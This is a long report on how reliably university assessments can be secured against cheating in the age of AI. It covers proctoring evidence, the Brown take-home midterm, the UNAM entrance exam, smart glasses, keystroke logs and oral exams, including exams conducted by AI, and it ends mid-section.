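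Students averaged 74.3 per cent on the proctored tests and 89.4 per cent on the others. After adjusting for test difficulty, test length, and differences between students and sections, the researchers estimated that proctoring lowered scores by 17.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 14.8 to 19.6). Proctored students also used less of the time allowed, 20 per cent compared with 41 per cent. Looking up answers takes time, so one would expect this difference if many unsupervised students were doing it.

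One instructor gave medical terminology tests in a locked browser without video, and scores were 7.5 points higher than on tests with no controls. The locked browser presumably did not improve students' knowledge, and because only one section used it, the difference may have come from the instructor or the students. Still, the result gives no reason to think that locking the browser is enough.

Instructors chose whether to use proctoring, so the main comparison was not randomised. In *Cheating in online courses*, Dendir and Maxwell (2020) avoided part of this problem by studying two courses, in microeconomics and geography, that introduced webcam proctoring for everyone without changing their content or exams. Average scores fell by 10 to 20 per cent, according to Bergmans and colleagues' summary, and the fall remained after Dendir and Maxwell adjusted for other differences.

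Hylton and colleagues, whose experiment Bergmans and colleagues also summarise, found that unproctored students scored only 3 per cent higher than proctored ones, and suggested that the camera had made the proctored students anxious. Anxiety explains less well Dendir and Maxwell's finding that students' characteristics predicted their scores better once proctoring began. If proctoring had mainly added stress, which affects some people far more than others, scores should have become harder to predict. The better predictions are what we would expect if proctoring had mainly stopped cheating, which lets weak students score like strong ones.

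The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. The table includes an experiment by Vazquez and colleagues with 974 microeconomics students, some supervised by a person in the room and others by webcam.

| Study | Supervision | How much higher unsupervised students scored |
|---|---|---|
| Alessio and colleagues | Webcam | 17 points |
| Dendir and Maxwell | Webcam | 10–20% |
| Hylton and colleagues | Webcam | 3% |
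| Vazquez and colleagues | In person | 11–15% |
| Vazquez and colleagues | Webcam | 5% on the first exam, 0.8% on the second |

Vazquez and colleagues thought the gap was larger in the classroom course because those students knew one another and could collaborate when nobody was watching. A meta-analysis of proctored and unproctored ability tests by Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs found that people scored higher without supervision, especially when they could easily look up the answers online. This finding has become more important since 2020 because chatbots can answer many questions that search engines could not.

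### Unsupervised and remote exams since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence in favour of unsupervised exams comes from Jason Chan and Dahwi Ahn of Iowa State University. They compared students' scores on exams taken in person with the same students' scores on unsupervised exams taken at home after the sudden move online in spring 2020. Students who did well on one kind of exam tended to do well on the other. In a summary for Iowa State University (2023), Chan and Ahn also reported no evidence that cheating had helped some students more than others. In one survey, however, more than 70 per cent of college teachers had called cheating a significant problem in online exams.

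A high correlation between the two sets of scores shows that the unsupervised exam ranked students in roughly the right order, but not that few people cheated. If everybody consulted their notes and gained ten points, the correlation would not change. Newton and Essex reviewed surveys of cheating in online exams and found that students often admitted to it and that admissions became more common during the pandemic. Cheating could have been common and the correlation still high if the help available in 2020 did little to change the ranking.

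AI is more likely to disturb the correlation between home and supervised scores, because someone who submits a chatbot's answers gets the chatbot's mark, whatever their own ability. Suppose that honest scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 15, that both exams measure ability perfectly, and that anyone who uses AI at home scores 95. If a randomly chosen fifth of the class uses AI, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.72. If half the class does, it falls to 0.46. Chan and Ahn's result was reasonable evidence about online exams in 2020, but it is a poor reason to trust one now. Laurent Lessard, an engineer at Northeastern University, said that AI could complete a semester-long college course in about two hours (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*).

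The largest recent test of remote proctoring, UNAM's entrance exam, had discouraging results. Harvey (2026), in *Mexico's Top University Cancels 3,000 Exam Scores Over Suspected AI Cheating*, reports that more than 158,000 people sat the exam in May and June, the first time UNAM had held it online. In the previous five years, about 3.5 per cent of applicants got 100 or more answers right. In 2026 the share rose so much that the university began a formal review and annulled about 2 per cent of the exams.

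Mexico News Daily's *Inside the massive cheating scandal shaking UNAM, Mexico's top university* quotes Eduardo Backhoff, an assessment expert, who thought it highly unlikely that the exam had become easier or the applicants cleverer. The possibility of cleverer applicants deserves a little more weight, because UNAM had moved online partly to attract applicants from outside Mexico City. Even so, a large jump in top scores in the first year of remote testing is hard to explain without cheating.

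The annulments do not show how much of that cheating the system caught. Any cheater it missed may have taken an honest applicant's place. Rejected applicants demanded that UNAM hold the exam again in person. Some professional bodies have already given up remote testing.

### A take-home exam at Brown

On 13 December 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine at Brown University in Rhode Island. The next day, the university cancelled nearly all of that term's remaining in-person exams (*Cancelling Fall 2025 In-Person Exams and Extending Grading Deadlines*, 2025). When teaching resumed, some students were still afraid to sit in a classroom, so Roberto Serrano, an economist who had taught at Brown for 34 years, offered his advanced welfare economics course a take-home midterm for the first time. The exam was closed-book, with no notes or AI allowed, and students signed an academic integrity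 pledge.

*'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that 86 students took the exam on 5 March. They averaged 96, and 40 got a perfect 100. In earlier years the average had ranged from 65 to about 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual because students had unlimited time.

Serrano's graders put the questions into ChatGPT. One question had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT gave a convoluted proof by contradiction, as dozens of students had. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026), Serrano also noticed that students who studied together had handed in identical answers and lost marks on the same questions.

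Serrano told the class that the final exam would be in person and that the midterm would not count unless the final's results roughly matched it. He did not try to punish individual students. The Next Web's *'We cannot choose to become idiots'* reports that 18 students dropped the course after the announcement and nine more missed the final. Of these 27 students, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm.

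| Midterm score | Sat the final | Dropped out or stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 22 |
| Below 100 | 41 | 5 |

Of the students with perfect scores, 55 per cent left, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. The 59 who sat the three-hour final averaged 48.6, the lowest in the course's history, and 19 of them failed. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* notes that only two students came within 10 per cent of their midterm score. The highest mark was 95, and Svrluga reports that the student who earned it had also scored 95 on the midterm. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that Serrano voided the midterm and made the final worth 80 per cent of the grade.

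Serrano thinks at least 50 students cheated and that no other explanation is possible, but some of the fall in scores has other explanations. The midterm had no time limit and the final lasted three hours, so slow but honest students would have done worse on the final. The two exams also had different questions. Sitting in an exam room a few months after a shooting must have been hard for some of the class, including two students who had survived serious wounds.

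The class was also unusually large. Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026) quotes reporting that the course normally attracted up to 30 students, and Serrano attributes the rise to 86 to the promise of take-home exams. Students who choose a course for its easier exams are probably weaker or less committed. This could explain much of the low average on the final, but it makes the midterm scores harder to explain, because a weaker class should have scored below the usual range on a harder exam.

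Unlimited time better explains the midterm, but it would not lead dozens of students to the same contrived proof when an easier one was available. It also doesn't explain why students with perfect scores were the most likely to leave. Their departure doesn't account for the low average on the final either. Even if all 27 had taken it and scored 80, the class average would have been only 58. Widespread cheating is therefore by far the best explanation, though it is less clear how much of it was AI use and how much was students copying one another. A supervised exam with no time limit would have helped separate the effects of cheating and time.

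The evidence is much weaker against any particular student. Someone who fell from 100 to 50 may have used ChatGPT, or may have spent ten honest hours on the midterm and panicked in the final. Serrano sent his data to Brown's academic code committee, which eventually asked for a separate complaint against each suspect, with copies of their exams. Serrano told The Decoder's source that this was "ridiculous", and preparing 50 cases would be a lot of work. But the committee was right that a class average cannot prove that a particular student cheated. Serrano's solution was better than 50 hearings, because the supervised final gave him grades he could trust without proving who had cheated on the midterm. However, students who had earned their midterm marks honestly lost them too.

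Larger datasets suggest that the problem extends beyond Brown. The Decoder describes a University of California, Berkeley, study of more than 500,000 grades at a large university in Texas. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and programming, and the rise was concentrated in those that relied on unsupervised homework. Serrano has abandoned take-home exams and will not count homework toward the final grade. In May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted to put supervisors in every exam room, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams.

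### Smart glasses and other wearables

An invigilated exam room is secure only if the invigilator can recognise banned items. Smart glasses look much like ordinary ones but can contain a camera, an internet connection and a small display that only the wearer can see. Forman, a reporter for Radio New Zealand, describes how an invigilator at the University of Auckland noticed a student wearing a pair during a 2026 test, after an announcement had explicitly banned them. The university took the glasses away, let the student finish, and later imposed a penalty that it would not disclose.

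Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports similar cases elsewhere. An applicant to a leading medical school in Taiwan was caught because the frame of their glasses gave off heat, and supervisors in South Korea caught people wearing smart glasses in English tests. Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, says most such discoveries are luck. Nobody has a reliable way to measure what supervisors miss.

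AI glasses can answer exam questions well enough to be useful for cheating. In a test by engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, a pair scored 92.5 per cent on an undergraduate exam, which would have placed it in the top five of more than 100 students. The test did not measure whether a student could wear the glasses for a whole exam without anyone noticing.

In a 2024 survey of New Zealand undergraduates, 2 per cent admitted using devices such as smart glasses or watches in exams (Ross, *Two-thirds of New Zealand undergraduates admit to cheating*). Direct questions miss people who lie, and the glasses have since become better and cheaper, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher. But it would have to be far higher to match what happened in Serrano's take-home exam.

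Exam halls have several partial remedies. *Smart glasses, AI ushering in new era of cheating on college campuses* (Jeon, 2026) reports that a teaching assistant at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul inspected every student's eyewear during a midterm in April 2026. Auckland's invigilators look for glasses with unusually broad hinges or bridges. If a student needs the glasses to see, the invigilators cover the camera with masking tape instead of confiscating them. The computer science department there has mostly moved to pen and paper, with multiple-choice questions that differ from student to student. Varying the questions is a good defence against students who share answers, including those who photograph a paper and send it to others, but it is less useful against an AI system that can read each student's own paper.

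Besides glasses, Deakin researchers listed earbuds, rings, pendants, watches and hearing aids in *'No defence' against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026), a Times Higher Education article. Jha (2026) writes in *Unis are going back to in-person exams* that the University of Sydney was investigating whether people had used miniature cameras to record and distribute exam questions, and that England's exam regulator had warned about concealed earpieces. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks the university is coping for now but that smart contact lenses would be "checkmate".

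For an institution choosing how to examine people this year, the exam hall is still much safer than a take-home paper or a webcam-supervised exam. A student who cheats in the hall has to bring a device, hide it for hours and use it near a supervisor, whereas a student at home only has to open a browser. Corbin believes that universities have already lost, because the expense and social harm of searching everybody would outweigh the benefits. *AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* (2026) calls the devices a structural threat to the degree as proof of competence. Both may turn out to be right, but they are comparing today's exam hall with a perfectly secure one rather than with the available alternatives.

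### What supervision costs

Supervising an exam in a hall takes surprisingly little staff time. Two invigilators could supervise the 59 students in Serrano's final with six hours of paid work between them. If those students had sat it at home, watching every recording in full would have taken 177 hours. Software reduces that time by flagging what people should review, but cheating it does not flag can still go unnoticed. Checking for wearables adds time in the hall. At 20 seconds a student, one person would need 100 minutes to inspect the glasses of 300 students.

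In-person exams also require a building, and everyone has to travel to it. UNAM's online exam spared applicants outside the capital the trip, and Serrano's take-home midterm let frightened students stay out of the classroom. Institutions that return to exam halls lose these benefits. They can also set only work that fits into a few hours, which critics say tests too little.

Remote proctoring makes many people anxious. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 American undergraduates who had taken exams under Proctorio, and most said that proctored exams were more stressful. Students who were anxious about exams in general felt this more strongly. Worry about being wrongly flagged did not appear to reduce their scores directly.

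That is mildly reassuring, but the students who answered the survey had averaged 218 points out of 255 in the course, against 194 for those who did not. The people whom proctoring harmed most may therefore be missing from the survey. In an earlier study by the same researchers, anxiety was more closely linked to poor results among students with a remote proctor than among those in a supervised test centre, mostly because of the students who were already very anxious. Only 44 students in that comparison had a remote proctor. Some people also avoid proctored tests. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues, which Bergmans and colleagues summarise, 30 per cent of participants withdrew from a proctored test and 19 per cent from an unproctored one.

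The rules can be especially hard on disabled people. UNAM forbade examinees to read questions aloud, cover their faces or look away repeatedly. A student with a tic disorder, or one who reads aloud to follow a text, might break several of these rules without cheating. Software that compares each student with the group will also tend to flag anyone who moves or speaks differently. The Washington Post reported that some students had urinated at their desks because they were not allowed to leave the screen. An institution can agree on exceptions before the exam and tell the reviewers about them, but this works only if students disclose their conditions and the reviewers read the notes.

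Hearing aids and prescription glasses are the difficult cases in an exam hall. An invigilator cannot take them away without making the exam unfair, and a student should not have to explain their hearing loss in front of the whole room. Corbin's worry about having to "adjudicate human bodies" is most persuasive here. Private checks before the exam would help but would require more staff. Eaton, Kumar and colleagues, in *AI Smart Glasses and the Future of Academic Integrity*, argue against treating AI glasses simply as cheating devices.

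Remote proctoring also brings a camera into people's homes. The Twente students disliked having to scan their rooms and install a browser extension, and they wanted to know how long the university would keep the recordings, who could watch them, and whether third parties would get copies. But about three-quarters considered Proctorio suitable for remote exams, and many would rather have sat the exam on campus. They were volunteers who had been able to question the organisers beforehand, so other students may be less accepting.

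Bergmans and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a person watches a small group of students live and records nothing. They expect it to deter casual cheating about as well as Proctorio does, and it would remove most worries about stored recordings. They have not tested it, and it would need many more supervisors. With ten students to a group, UNAM would have needed 15 times as many.

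## Process records and oral questioning

Nobody can supervise a student throughout an essay that takes three weeks to write. A teacher who wants to know who wrote it can still ask the student for records of how they produced it, or ask them to explain it. Neither check depends on recognising AI text.

### What the records contain

The simplest record is a version history, the earlier copies that a word processor saves as a document changes. It shows when the text grew and by how much, which was enough to reveal the pasted blocks in the Hingham case. A typing log is far more detailed. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used a program that stored the time of every key press and release, the cursor's position, and each insertion, deletion and paste.

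Authorship-tracking tools turn such data into a report for the student to share. Grammarly's tool, Authorship, needs access to the browser's clipboard to identify where pasted text came from. Mills describes a pre-launch version in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*. Its report gave the time spent on the document, a sped-up replay and a label for each passage, such as "AI-generated" or "human-authored". It labelled anything typed as human-authored, even though people can type out words they did not write.

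### Composing and copying

People pause and revise more when they compose text than when they copy it. To measure the difference, Crossley and colleagues chose 500 good argumentative essays written before ChatGPT came out and paid online workers to copy them word for word.

| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (ignoring those under 0.2 seconds) | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
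| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Share of the typed text that survived | 82% | 95% |

A classifier trained on 70 per cent of these logs correctly classified 297 of the remaining 300. It misclassified some people who had composed their essays with hardly any insertions or deletions. Crossley and colleagues suggest that these writers may have planned unusually well or used GPT-3, an earlier AI model that was already available, but there was no way to tell which from the logs.

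The copyists had no reason to disguise their copying, so 99 per cent is probably the best case. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reports accuracy of over 95 per cent in a controlled experiment and over 90 per cent in large-scale assessment. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, tested a harder case, in which 90 participants paraphrased ChatGPT's answers as they typed. The best of three models missed about 17 per cent of these answers and wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the honest ones. If one essay in ten broke the rule, only 35 per cent of the flags would be correct.

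The models also transferred badly to new data. One trained on two older collections of logs classified nearly every log in the new collection the same way. A university would therefore have to test such a model on its own students before relying on it. Bucknell University reports that Rajesh Kumar, who worked on the study, does not think keystroke detection is ready to be used alone to decide cases.

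### Why a log shows typing and not thinking

Crossley and colleagues rely on a theory that divides writing into proposing ideas, putting them into words, typing the words and evaluating the result. A log records the typing, and researchers infer the rest from pauses and revisions. A student who works from an AI outline skips much of the proposing but still has to find the words and revise them, so the log will probably look like ordinary composition.

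Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, studied 1,447 sessions in which people could accept suggestions from GPT-3 as they wrote, and 400 simulated sessions in which somebody pasted in almost the whole document and then made light edits. Their classifier caught nearly all of the simulated pasting and mistook only one real session for it. It was much worse at distinguishing writers who had accepted several suggestions from those who had accepted few or none, even though 93 per cent of the AI's characters remained in the final text.

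Davalos and Zhang call this desirable because students who use AI as permitted should not be flagged, but it would be a serious weakness under a total ban. The success with pasting is also less impressive than it sounds because they designed the simulated behaviour themselves, as they partly acknowledge.

Real students also paste for innocent reasons, such as drafting in another program, dictating, or working offline. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays come straight from a chatbot, and that a check on large pastes catches 97 of them. If 90 of the 900 honest students paste in their own drafts, the check flags them too, and barely half of its flags are correct. Requiring everyone to write in one monitored document would prevent many of these errors, but it would inconvenience students who prefer to write by hand first. Retyping one's own draft can also look suspicious. In one of the older collections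 that Mehta and colleagues used, the "copied" examples were people retyping their own earlier work.

### Forgery, surveillance and clearing the innocent

People can fake a typing log, just as they can fake an essay. When Mehta and colleagues generated false typing records to accompany AI text, two of their three detection models accepted more than 93 per cent of them. The third rejected them all, but in another test it had misjudged about four in ten genuine logs from people it had not seen before. After retraining on the forgeries, the first two caught every one, but the researchers tested them only on forgeries from the same generator.

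Detailed logs are also intrusive. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick out one person among 1,000. This could help catch ghostwriters, but it makes a typing log a biometric record. A full replay also shows a teacher every sentence the student deleted or changed. Davalos and Zhang found that much coarser records, taken as rarely as every 45 seconds and without the text itself, were enough to spot wholesale pasting. They want universities to first check error rates for different groups, since people writing in a second language pause differently, and then to tell students what they log and show them the same timeline that staff see.

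These records may be most useful for clearing students under suspicion. Suppose a detector flags an essay, leaving a 50 per cent chance that AI wrote it, and the student produces a log that looks like ordinary composition. If 95 per cent of honest students could produce such a log, but only 20 per cent of those who used AI, the probability of AI use falls to 17 per cent. Grammarly lets students decide whether to share a report and withdraw it later, which removes much of the objection about surveillance. But students have less choice if most honest students keep records, because anyone without one starts to look guilty. A university can avoid this by accepting other evidence, such as the notes and plans that the autistic student supplied in the ombudsman's case.

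### A short viva on submitted work

Students in a course on AI products at New York University's Stern School of Business handed in well-written projects, but many could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, argue that this happened too consistently for nerves to explain it. A viva makes such questioning a formal check.

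A teacher planning a 15-minute viva on a history essay, for example, first decides whether to question everyone, only the students under suspicion, or a random sample. The viva should take place within days of submission, because students forget, and the ombudsman upheld a complaint about a university that had waited too long. Beforehand, the teacher reads the essay and writes four or five questions about the student's choices, such as why the second half depends so heavily on one historian, what the student left out, and what would happen to the argument if a particular letter turned out to be a forgery.

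The student can consult a copy of the essay, since the questions test understanding rather than memory. The teacher follows up each answer, because a student with a rehearsed explanation can usually handle only a question or two, and marks each answer against written criteria before moving on. A recording lets someone else check the teacher's judgement later.

Failing a viva is evidence that a student used AI, but it may be weak evidence on its own. Suppose that half of the students who had AI write their essays fail the viva, along with 10 per cent of the honest ones, who are nervous or have forgotten what they wrote. In a class of 200 with 20 AI-written essays, 10 AI users and 18 honest students would fail. A failure multiplies the odds of a breach by 5, but only 36 per cent of those who fail broke the rule. If other evidence had already made the odds even, a failure would raise the probability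 of a breach to 83 per cent.

A failed viva shows that the student could not explain the work that day. If the course gives marks for explaining it, the teacher can deduct them without deciding who wrote the essay. A good performance doesn't prove authorship either, because a student can study a chatbot's essay beforehand. Ipeirotis and Rizakos reply that someone who can answer arbitrary follow-up questions has learned the material. That is a fair answer if the essay was meant to test knowledge of the subject, but not if it was meant to test writing.

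### How far examiners agree

Most research on oral exams (vivas) comes from medicine, where examiners usually test knowledge and clinical reasoning rather than authorship. Researchers use a reliability coefficient to measure how consistent the marks are, from 0 (differences between marks are all noise) to 1 (no noise). *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* reports 0.3 to 0.4 for unstructured vivas and 0.7 to 0.8 for vivas with a structured rating procedure. Multiple-choice tests usually exceed 0.8.

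A second examiner helps too. If one examination has reliability *R*, the average of *k* comparable ones has reliability

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

A second examiner raises reliability only from 0.35 to 0.52, and reaching 0.8 would take seven or eight examiners. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026), a review of 102 studies, gives a roughly similar figure of six to ten cases or examiners. Agreeing on questions and criteria in advance therefore appears to improve reliability more than adding a second examiner, and it costs far less, but it does not always work. *Enhancing medical assessment strategies* found low consistency between examiners in both structured and traditional vivas.

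Oral marks are only loosely related to written ones. In the studies that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed, correlations with written or practical exams ranged from 0.10 to 0.74, and several studies of structured vivas found about 0.5. If both sets of marks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about one in eight honest students whose written marks are two standard deviations above average would do worse than average in the viva. An excellent essay followed by a mediocre viva is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

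### Anxiety and bias

Student anxiety came up in 42 of the 102 studies, and concerns about equity, including race, gender and language, came up in 15. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that women sometimes did worse because of bias, and that standardising the exam reduced racial disparities in grades. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* describes two common errors. An examiner's first impression can outweigh what follows, and in the halo effect, the examiner's view of one quality influences their judgement of the others. A strong accent or a hesitant first answer could plausibly lower the marks for everything after it.

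Even with a perfectly impartial examiner, an oral exam rewards quick speech. Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that this can penalise people who stutter, process information slowly or think in a second language. One of their international students knew the material but struggled with "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". If 20 per cent of honest second-language speakers failed our imaginary viva instead of 10 per cent, a failure would multiply the odds of a breach by only 2.5. An institution that treated all failures alike would then wrongly accuse these students more often. Extra time and a practice run should help, and some students need a written alternative.

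### What it costs to question 200 students

With one examiner, 200 vivas of 15 minutes take 50 hours. A second examiner doubles the staff time to 100 hours, though the vivas still run for 50. At $25 an hour, the rate Ipeirotis and Rizakos use for human graders, the vivas would cost $1,250 with one examiner or $2,500 with two. Five minutes between students for notes and changeovers would add nearly 17 hours per examiner, and reading the essays would add more. If a university already allows 30 minutes to mark each essay, as Melbourne reportedly does, one-examiner vivas would increase marking time by half.

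### Exams conducted by AI

Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that instructors feel a need to look students "in the eye". Ipeirotis and Rizakos instead had their students take the final exam at home, at a time of their choosing, by talking to a synthetic voice. The voice agent asked about the student's own project and then about a case from the course. Three AI models from different companies graded the transcript and revised their scores based on one another's assessments, and one of them produced the final grade.

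The trial covered 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Grading cost about $0.29 per exam in autumn and $0.96 in spring, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the speech. A larger class would exceed the subscription, so Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest budgeting 11 cents a minute. At that rate, 200 exams of 15 minutes would cost $330. Writing the exam would also take four to eight hours, and reviewing doubtful grades would take further time.

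| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on which all three models agreed, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| The same, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Students who said it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Students who thought the examiner fair | 33% | 56% |

Ipeirotis and Rizakos attribute the increase in agreement to reasoning, because the models cited evidence from the transcript when they changed a score. But models that see one another's scores could converge on a wrong score and cite evidence for that too. The scores given before the discussion are a better measure of independent agreement, which was poor. In the first group, Google's Gemini gave an average of 16.3 out of 20, while Anthropic's Claude gave 13.0. The instructor's grades were closer to Gemini's, although the instructor accepted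 most of the stricter scores after reading the reasons for them. Nobody has compared the AI grades with those of experts who had not seen them, or checked whether the system treats different groups of students equally.

Some of the students' complaints arose because the first version often asked several questions at once and spoke in a voice cloned from a professor's conference speech, which one student wanted to sound "less mean". The second version had a calmer voice and asked multiple questions at once far less often. Even so, 53 per cent of the second group would have preferred a written exam, while 25 per cent preferred an AI examiner and 19 per cent a human one.

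### Remote orals and live prompting

Follow-up questions defeat a memorised script, but not an AI system that can hear the question and suggest an answer during the exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos made students record themselves by webcam, but they concede that neither the video nor the transcript would expose a fluent student who repeated such answers naturally. Live job interviews have the same weakness.

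A slow answer does not prove that a student is getting hidden help. The NYU software originally asked "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence, which interrupted students who were thinking. Ipeirotis and Rizakos now recommend waiting 30 seconds. The longer wait is fairer to honest students, but it also gives anyone with hidden help more time to use it.

A remote oral is harder to cheat in than an unsupervised essay, because the student has to sound convincing while speaking. But when the result matters, an institution should treat a remote oral as an exam that some people take with AI. An examiner in the same room can watch one student closely, which makes using a hidden device riskier than in a hall of 100, but a student could still use one.

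### Questioning everyone or a random sample

Spot checks cost less than questioning everyone. If a teacher questions a share *r* of submissions, chosen at random, and a viva exposes a share *d* of the breaches it examines, the chance of finding any particular breach is *rd*. For a student who breaks the rule *m* times, the chance of being found at least once is

1 − (1 − *rd*)^*m*

The table assumes a class of 200 and, as in the earlier example, a viva that exposes half of the breaches. The last column is for a student who has AI write ten assignments, with a separate draw for each.

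| Share questioned | Examiner hours per assignment | Chance of finding one breach | Chance of at least one find in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 10% | 5 | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100% | 50 | 50% | 99.9% |

Checking 20 per cent of the work takes a fifth of the effort of checking all of it, and gives a good chance of raising suspicion about a habitual cheat. Someone who uses AI only twice has a 19 per cent chance of coming under suspicion. The chance of conviction, which matters for deterrence, will be lower in both cases.

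Spot checks are a poor way to award marks because it would be unfair to grade some students on an oral exam that others never took. Questioning everyone avoids this and tests every student's understanding, but five times as many honest students fail as with a 20 per cent sample.

Questioning only students under suspicion finds more breaches per hour than questioning students at random. If half of the students a detector flags used AI, compared with a tenth of the class, questioning a flagged student is five times as likely to expose a breach as questioning a student chosen at random. But this approach misses anyone the detector misses, and the students questioned arrive already feeling accused. A teacher could question every flagged student and a small random sample of the rest, so that nobody can count on avoiding questions by avoiding a flag.

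The draw for oral questioning should take place after students submit their work. Students who have already been questioned should stay in the draw, or they will know they won't be questioned again. It also has to be random. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their first voice agent to choose at random from eight case studies, and it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams. They now use an ordinary random number generator.

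## Redesigning assessment around what can be secured

A degree contains far more work than a university can supervise or question students about. To redesign assessment around this limit, the university identifies the abilities it has to vouch for and tests them in secure assessments, which establish who did the work and with what help. It no longer treats a student's other work as proof of what they can do alone.

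### Changing the instructions or changing the task

Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu, who study assessment at Australian universities, argued for this kind of redesign in a 2025 paper. They distinguish discursive changes, which affect only what a university tells its students, from structural changes, which affect the task itself. AI bans and forms on which students declare their AI use are both discursive. Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* (2025) gives some of their examples of structural changes, such as having students write an essay under supervision or requiring a tutor to sign off laboratory work.

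When a teacher prints "no AI" at the top of the question for a 2,000-word essay, a student working at home can ignore the instruction and hand in an essay that looks like everyone else's. In a supervised room, that student would also have to get past the supervisor. The teacher therefore has little reason to think that students followed the instruction unless they wrote the essay under supervision.

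Corbin, Dawson and Liu mainly criticize the traffic-light scheme, in which red means no AI, amber means limited use and green means unrestricted use. They point out that cameras and police patrols enforce real traffic lights. A university's red light usually has no comparable enforcement, so it gives teachers an illusion of control and puts students who obey it at a disadvantage.

If the British students whom Gow, Illingworth and colleagues surveyed were telling the truth, about 78 in 100 would obey a red light banning AI. Corbin therefore went too far in telling Times Higher Education that instructing students about AI and imagining they will comply was "just not going to work", and in doubting that most students even read the instructions. But the marker cannot tell which students complied, so an employer looking at any one mark doesn't know whether the student earned it unaided.

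The three researchers also argue that no reliable detection technology exists. They are wrong about unaltered AI text, which the leading detectors recognise very well, but right about amber rules, which allow some uses of AI and forbid others. Better software will not help much with these rules. If a student may use AI to improve an essay's grammar but not to plan its argument, no detector can establish where the argument came from.

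Declarations have a different weakness, because an honest student who fears an accusation may leave the form blank. *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), a British body that reviews universities' standards, found that declaration forms had become almost routine at institutions that had responded to AI. Yet students told the QAA's researchers that they were reluctant to declare even legitimate use, and described adding errors to their work to make it look human.

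### The AI Assessment Scale

The AI Assessment Scale, developed by Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and colleagues, divides AI use more finely than traffic-light schemes do. Its five levels are no AI, AI for planning, collaboration with AI, full use of AI, and experimentation with new uses. Perkins, Furze and Roe defend it as a way for teachers to design tasks and talk to students about AI, not as a security measure. Their revised version reserves the no-AI level for controlled conditions.

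This is a good reply for the lowest level, because a no-AI task in a controlled room is already a structural change. The highest levels need no policing either. The middle levels are harder, because the teacher permits some uses of AI and forbids others in work that students do at home. The Hingham pupils were under a rule of this kind, and their school could enforce it because they had left such clear traces. The school would have had little evidence against a pupil who left none.

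The middle levels are still useful as advice. Students would benefit from hearing that there is decent evidence that ready-made answers hinder learning and that explanations can help. A teacher can recommend asking a chatbot to criticise a plan and then writing the draft alone. This does no harm as long as nobody treats the mark as proof that the student took the advice.

### Two lanes

The University of Sydney's two-lane approach sorts assessments into a secure lane, where students work in person under controlled conditions, and an open lane, where the university does not try to control AI use, with no partly restricted category between them. Liu helped devise this approach, so the 2025 paper is not a neutral comparison of the alternatives. The University of Bath has adopted a similar model in which, according to Fleming and Harrison-Graves, each assessment must either take place in a closed,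 AI-free environment or be designed on the assumption that students will use AI.

The secure lane certifies what students can do unaided, and the open lane is for learning and for work in which AI is a normal tool. A history department might test how well students interpret documents in a supervised exam, then ask them to plan a museum exhibition with any software they like. It would mark the plan on its accuracy and judgement, regardless of who or what drafted the captions.

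A department can't create an open assessment just by deleting the AI ban from an old essay question. If a chatbot can produce a first-class answer from the question alone, the marks will show little except who used one. Fleming and Harrison-Graves therefore want universities to check that tasks permitting AI still test what the course is meant to teach.

The open lane is also awkward for students who refuse to use AI on environmental or ethical grounds. Staff who spoke to the QAA disagreed about what to do. Some universities permit or encourage AI but never require it, while others require it and offer no alternative. Neither policy is entirely fair. Where AI is optional, students who opt out still compete with those who use it, and students told the QAA that AI had already "raised the bar" for everyone. Some students can also afford better tools than others, but a university can solve that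 problem by giving the whole class the same one.

University leaders seem to like the two-lane idea. Slides published by Wonkhe (2026), a news site about British higher education, summarise interviews with leaders at 28 or more universities and report a shift from traffic lights to "open vs closed" assessments. But the QAA reviewed its own reports on institutions and found two-lane models more often in policies and guidance than in established practice, probably because rewriting a policy is much easier than finding exam rooms for every large course.

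### Mapping a whole degree

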